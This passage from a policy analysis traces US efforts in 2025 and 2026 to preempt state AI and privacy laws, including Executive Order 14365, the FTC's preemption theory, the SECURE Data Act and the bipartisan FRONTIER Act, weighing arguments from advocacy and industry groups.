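Butler still wanted Congress to pass a strong privacy law, and said a weak one that authorized existing surveillance practices would be "a disaster". He did not discuss trading a privacy law for preemption of state AI laws, though his preference for a floor suggests that EPIC would resist such a trade.

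### The defense bill and the case for a pause

Cruz said in September that the moratorium was "not at all dead". In November, President Trump and Steve Scalise endorsed the idea, and Scalise said he would put a version into the annual defense bill, which Congress was trying to finish by the end of the year. Opposition again came from both parties. According to PYMNTS, Democratic Senator Adam Schiff, Republican Senator Josh Hawley, and the Republican governors of Florida and Utah objected. The lawmakers drafting the defense bill did not support it either, and it never officially became part of the bill. The ACLU later said that Congress had "twice overwhelmingly rejected" preemption of state AI laws, which is a fair description of the July vote, but the second attempt never came to a vote.

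In December, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) contrasted these attempts with the earlier privacy bills. Butler wrote that the talks on those bills were bipartisan, and that the bills would have set a federal standard while preserving state authority outside its scope. Trump and Cruz, by contrast, wanted to pause state laws before outlining a replacement. EPIC evidently regarded preemption alone as much worse than the bargain it had considered in 2022 and 2024.

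On January 28, 2026, supporters asked Congress to try again. In *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity and more than forty others called for a temporary override of certain AI-specific state laws while Congress works on a national framework. The signers included the trade group NetChoice and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had proposed a pause the previous April.

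Like TechFreedom the year before, they argued that a few states could set the rules for the whole country. They also argued that differing state laws would raise prices and hurt startups most, since large firms can absorb the cost of compliance. The signers stressed that existing laws and federal agencies would remain in place during the pause. They said a time limit would keep Congress from locking in permanent rules before people understood the technology.

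The point about startups is plausible. But the signers gave no cost figures, did not name two state AI laws that conflict, and did not say how long the pause should last. They mentioned the hundreds of AI bills that states had introduced, but that number is a poor measure of the burden because many bills never become law.

The groups in the joint letters had argued that existing laws were not enough without state transparency rules. So little is known about the workings of many AI systems, they said, that regulators would struggle to enforce even ordinary discrimination law. A rejected job applicant who doesn't know that software scored the application has little chance of proving that the software was biased. The January letter did not address this problem.

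A temporary ban on state laws can also become permanent. Congress made its temporary limits on state credit reporting laws permanent in 2003, before they could expire. When the Senate was considering a five-year ban, Butler predicted that AI developers would use the time to build their systems and then tell Congress that the systems were too complex to regulate.

### The executive route

The administration had already begun to look for ways around Congress. In July 2025 it proposed in its AI Action Plan to use federal funding as leverage against state AI laws, and Consumer Reports complained that nobody could tell which laws would count as "burdensome" or which funds were at risk. On December 11, after the defense bill attempt had stalled, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It gave instructions to several agencies, and Butler thought each of them was on weak legal ground:

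| Agency | Instruction | Butler's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws | It lacks standing to sue over these laws and can only support other people's cases |
| Commerce Department | List states with "onerous" AI laws and deny them broadband money not needed for building networks | Cruz had needed a bill to add such a condition, so existing law presumably does not allow it |
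| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws | It has authority over communications providers, not AI companies |
| Federal Trade Commission | Issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs | No such laws exist, and the commission's statute would not preempt them |

These objections rest on the argument that only federal law can displace state law. A president's policy preferences are not federal law, and an agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Butler wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Commenting on a draft of the order, CDT's Travis Hall said that preemption was a question for Congress, which had "considered and rejected" it.

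Butler was probably right that the order could not displace any state law by itself. But he overstated the limits on the Justice Department. The federal government has sued states over preempted laws before, and in *Arizona v. United States* (2012) it persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down most of the disputed parts of a state immigration law. The government's bigger problem is that there is little federal AI law for a state to conflict with, whereas Congress had legislated heavily on immigration. Butler's argument about broadband money is suggestive but not conclusive, since Cruz might have wanted a statute to be safe.

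The order also called for a proposal to Congress, and the White House published it on March 20, 2026. The four-page framework asked for broad preemption of state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws*. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their zoning powers over data centers and control of their own purchasing. They could not regulate AI development or penalize developers for what other people did with their products.

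The framework offered little on privacy in return. It asked Congress to "affirm that existing child privacy protections apply to AI systems", to give parents more control over children's privacy settings, and to require "privacy protective" age checks. It did not call for stronger data protection for children, although bills to provide it had bipartisan support. Its seven subjects did not include a general privacy law. COPPA limits data collection only for children under 13, so affirming it would not protect job applicants or tenants. Broadband Breakfast reported that EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

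Court challenges have so far been inconclusive. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the state replaced the act in May 2026 before any court ruled. The suits' influence on the legislature is hard to judge because AI companies had been lobbying to weaken the act for at least a year.

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its proposed policy statement. Under the draft's theory of conflict preemption, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the reasoning appears to be that a state makes a company deceive its customers if it requires the company to change accurate AI output, perhaps to avoid a discriminatory result.

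EPIC replied in comments on July 31 that the commission "does not have the authority to preempt state law". That answers only part of the theory, because the commission can say that the statute itself preempts state law and that the commission is only explaining the statute's effect. EPIC's better argument is that there is no conflict. Any state law is preempted to the extent that it actually conflicts with federal law, so the draft's wording decides little. A company can test hiring software for bias without deceiving anyone, and the notices that Colorado's new act requires are hard to portray as deceptive.

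At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still described the commission's statement as a proposal and called it an open question whether the task force or the commission's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

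## 2026: a Republican privacy bill and a bipartisan AI bill

Two House bills reopened the question in 2026. On April 21, nine Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), whose full title is *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026). In June, one of the nine, Jay Obernolte of California, released a draft AI bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The privacy bill is a bigger threat than the AI bill to state laws on automated decisions, the AI laws that privacy groups have defended most.

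### The SECURE Data Act

The bill would let people see, correct, delete and transfer the data companies hold on them. They could opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and some automated decisions. Companies would need consent to use sensitive data, such as health diagnoses or precise location.

The privacy bill's "data minimization" section would only limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for purposes the company chooses and discloses. ADPPA and APRA, the bipartisan bills of 2022 and 2024, mostly tied the limit to what the person had asked for. Under the new bill, a flashlight app could collect its users' location for advertising if it disclosed that purpose and they consented. Connecticut's attorney general has called similar wording in that state's law an "exploitable standard".

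Individuals could not sue. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the act, but they would first have to notify the company and wait 45 days. If the company fixed the problem in that time and promised in writing not to repeat it, it would not have violated the act. In *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026), EPIC's deputy director gave the example of Texas' suit against the insurer Allstate for secretly collecting and selling location data. Under the bill, Allstate could have avoided any penalty by stopping within 45 days.

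The preemption clause, Section 15, is a single sentence. It would displace any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", and unlike the clauses in ADPPA and APRA, it makes no exceptions.

### What a Maryland resident would lose

Suppose a woman in Maryland installs an app that compares gas prices and asks for her precise location. Under Maryland's privacy law, the app may use her location only as strictly necessary to show her nearby prices, and may not sell it.

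Under the SECURE Data Act, the app could also sell her location to a data broker that supplies car insurers, or use it to build an advertising profile, as long as it disclosed this and she consented. Her consent would have to be "specific" and "informed", so a regulator could object to a clause buried in the terms of service. But unlike many states' laws, the bill doesn't expressly rule out consent through general terms. It also doesn't ban manipulative designs such as a bright "accept" button beside a hidden "disagree" option, though over a dozen states do.

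Some of her other rights would change too:

| Subject | Maryland now | SECURE Data Act |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of ordinary data | Only what the service she requested reasonably requires | What the company's disclosed purposes reasonably require |
| Browser signal that opts her out of targeted ads and data sales | Companies must honor it | The Commerce Department has three years to report on whether such signals are feasible |
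| Who receives her data | She can ask the company | The company's privacy notice must list categories of recipients |
| Her 14-year-old's right to delete data | The teenager can use it | Only a parent can use it |

Fitzgerald listed the right to ask about recipients among the protections missing from the bill. The bill does lack that right, but the required notice would make up for some of the loss.

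Users of small apps could fare worse. The act would cover companies that handle data on more than 200,000 people a year and have at least $25 million in revenue, or that handle data on 100,000 people and earn a quarter of their revenue from selling it. Section 15 has no such limits, so read literally, it would displace Maryland's rules even for companies too small for the act to cover.

### The AI laws on EPIC's list

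EPIC attached to its June 3 testimony a list of state laws it believed the bill would preempt. The list includes 22 comprehensive privacy laws, breach notification laws in all 50 states, and dozens of laws meant to protect minors online. Under automated decisions, EPIC listed Colorado's AI Act and California's regulations on automated decision-making.

EPIC is probably right about both. The bill has its own rules on automated decisions, so a state law on the same kind of decision "relates to" them on any ordinary reading. California's regulations also depend on a privacy statute that the bill would displace. Other entries are more doubtful. A court might find that a state ban on sharing intimate images without consent is too remotely connected to the bill. IAPP was more cautious than EPIC. It expected the clause to override state consumer privacy laws and data broker registries and "possibly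 some sectoral state laws".

In return, people would get a very narrow federal right. Before relying on profiling to deny someone health care, rental housing or a job, a company would have to disclose the profiling and explain how to opt out. But the rule applies only if the decision involves "no human review, involvement, oversight, or intervention". A landlord could avoid it by having an employee glance at each tenant score before rejecting the applicant. EFF objected to the bill's definition of profiling for the same reason. The definition covers only "solely automated" processing, and EFF warned that "the flimsiest human review" would be enough to avoid it. Colorado's act would still cover the landlord if an employee glanced at the scores, and it applies to more kinds of decisions.

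The bill's exemptions narrow the right further. It exempts organizations covered by HIPAA, including most hospitals and health insurers. Its definition of "consumer" leaves out anyone acting in an "employment context", which probably includes job applicants. That leaves rental housing as the main area where the right would clearly apply. Yet because the bill mentions employment decisions, companies could argue that it preempts state rules on hiring software. Job applicants might then lose their state protections without gaining the federal right.

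The bill would bar companies from processing data in ways that federal discrimination law already prohibits, and the Federal Trade Commission could not enforce that provision. When House leaders cut stronger civil rights rules from APRA in 2024, EPIC, CDT and the ACLU turned against that draft.

EFF also objected that many people do not want companies to train AI models on their personal data, but nothing in the bill would restrict companies from collecting, using or keeping data to "develop" or "improve" a technology. The bill's exception for this is a little narrower than EFF suggested, because it covers "internal research" for those purposes and does not extend to selling the data. Still, a company could plausibly describe training a model on its own customers' data as internal research. The exception overrides the rest of the act, apparently including the consent rule for sensitive data.

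### A model many states adopted

Supporters emphasize that the bill resembles state privacy laws. The House committee's leaders said it follows a "successful model" that Republican, Democratic and divided states have already enacted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, said more than 2,500 state lawmakers of both parties had supported this approach. IAPP reported that the bill's drafters point out that the usual state model, like the bill, has no private right of action. The free-market Reason Foundation, in *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency*, agreed that the bill largely tracks existing state laws, except California's, which also covers employees and job applicants.

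Fitzgerald replied that the model spread because of lobbying. Technology companies helped draft it, and it first appeared in 2019 in Washington state, where it failed. An industry lobbyist then encouraged a Virginia lawmaker to introduce a similar bill, which became law in 2021, and industry groups promoted Virginia's version elsewhere. She quoted Whitney Westerfield, a Republican state senator in Kentucky who had proposed a stronger law. Westerfield said the state's chamber of commerce, informed by companies such as AT&T and Amazon, had pressed for his bill not to advance.

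This history explains why so many weak laws look alike, but lobbying does not by itself make a law bad. A simpler answer to the Chamber is that the 2,500 lawmakers voted for state laws that their states could later strengthen, so their votes are not evidence that they wanted a federal ceiling. Some states have since strengthened their laws. Virginia, whose law became the model, has banned the sale of some sensitive data, and the bill would override that ban.

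Even so, EPIC overstated how weak the bill is. Fitzgerald testified at one point that its standard was weaker than the weakest state law, and at another that it was weaker than "nearly every one" of the Virginia-style laws. The second claim is safer, and EFF likewise called the bill weaker than "most" state laws. The bill omits some common protections, such as requirements that companies assess risky uses of data, found in 19 of the 22 state laws, and that they honor browser opt-out signals, found in 12.

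### Worse than no law?

EPIC's main conclusion was that a federal privacy law with weak rules and broad preemption is worse than none. Fitzgerald (2026) had made the same argument on May 4 in *America needs a strong privacy law. The SECURE Data Act isn't it*. Unlike the bipartisan bills EPIC had supported, the SECURE Data Act combined broader preemption with rules weaker than those in most state laws.

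EPIC's conclusion is hard to dispute for Maryland and California. In January 2026, California opened a tool that lets residents send one deletion request to all registered data brokers, and more than 280,000 people had used it by April, according to the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy (2026). The federal bill would create a national registry of brokers, but people would have to follow a link to each broker's instructions.

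The conclusion is less obvious for the 28 states without a comprehensive privacy law. Their residents would gain rights to see and delete their data and to refuse its sale. But the bill would also repeal the Video Privacy Protection Act, which lets people sue for $2,500 if a company discloses their viewing history, and it might block privacy suits under state common law. Many people who have never sued anyone would probably notice the new rights more than losing the ability to sue in these cases.

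EPIC's stronger argument is that states could not later improve on the federal rules. EFF likewise objected that states could not protect their residents from privacy threats nobody can yet foresee.

The same problem arises with children. The bill would require a parent's consent before a company could process data collected from anyone aged 13 to 15, which Fitzgerald thought would send parents so many requests that they would soon ignore them. The bill would also threaten both state limits on addictive feeds and lawsuits like the one in which Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok agreed in May to pay a Kentucky school district $27 million. Defendants in such cases would probably argue that claims about personalized feeds relate to the act.

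### The Obernolte-Trahan AI draft

The AI bill began as a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. In their Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they praised state AI proposals as "serious work" but argued that AI's risks cross state lines and that only a bipartisan law would last.

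The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. That wording did not cover state laws on how companies use AI. Colorado's requirement to notify rejected applicants would therefore have been fairly safe, but a state could have had trouble requiring developers to test a model for bias before release.

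Unlike the 2025 moratorium, this draft offered federal AI rules in return. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) said the draft would "federalize" California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it covered transparency, safety incident reports, whistleblower protections and outside verification of developers' safety work.

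Its preemption clause also covered more than safety laws. Trahan's office said the clause would override a California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. These summaries can help people find out what kinds of personal data went into a model. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the plan did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI.

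### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill would place the heaviest duties on the biggest companies, which would have to publish safety plans, undergo outside audits and report serious incidents.

Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the section targets laws like California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB-315. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether it would displace laws already in force, though the sponsors evidently wanted it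 to. The sponsors' summary gives no end date for the limit, whereas the June draft set a three-year bar.

The act's savings clause preserves generally applicable state laws, as well as state laws that protect minors, regulate companies and people that use AI, or govern states' own purchases and use of AI. Colorado's duties for companies that use decision software would remain, as would most state privacy rules. States would lose some power to write rules for frontier developers, but their attorneys general could help enforce the federal act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

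Advocates viewed the revised bill more favorably but remained divided. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, endorsed it, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Nat Purser, who had criticized the June draft, welcomed the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in another release on the site. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, acknowledged improvements but still objected to the preemption clause and complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

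### Trahan's proposal for a floor

On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a further revision that would change Section 9 to "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under it, state laws more protective than the federal act would remain in force. Trahan had not released the full text by November 29.

EPIC, EFF, Consumer Reports and CDT have generally preferred this structure, so it should remove much of their usual objection to preemption, though this is an inference from their general positions. The wording still matters because California's law might be stricter than the federal act on incident reports and looser on audits, and somebody would have to decide which parts count as more protective. If a federal regulator made that decision, as under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, an administration hostile to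 state AI laws would have considerable influence.

For industry, a floor removes much of the point of a federal law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants a single national standard and has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast noted that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate is also a poor guide to the effects of the FRONTIER Act, which would leave most state AI laws alone even with a ceiling. The usual worry about startups is also weak here, because the audit requirement applies only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

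### The bills and the next Congress

The privacy and AI bills are separate. The SECURE Data Act has no rules for frontier models, and the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act includes no general privacy rights. But Section 15 of the SECURE Data Act would, on its own, combine privacy rules with preemption of state AI laws. A member who opposed preemption in the FRONTIER Act could vote for much more preemption in a bill that is nominally about privacy.

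Neither bill has much time left. The SECURE Data Act had its subcommittee hearing on June 3. The FRONTIER Act was still with the committees that received it in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and Trahan was rewriting it in November. The June AI draft was never a formal bill. Any bill Congress has not enacted when the current session ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

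Democrats will then control the House and its committees. That hurts the prospects of the SECURE Data Act, which had no Democratic sponsor when it was introduced. The FRONTIER Act has better prospects, with three sponsors from each party, and Trahan will be in the majority. But a House bill that sets a federal floor would still need the Senate's agreement. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. President Trump, whose White House asked for broad preemption in March, would have to sign any compromise, or Congress would have to override his veto.
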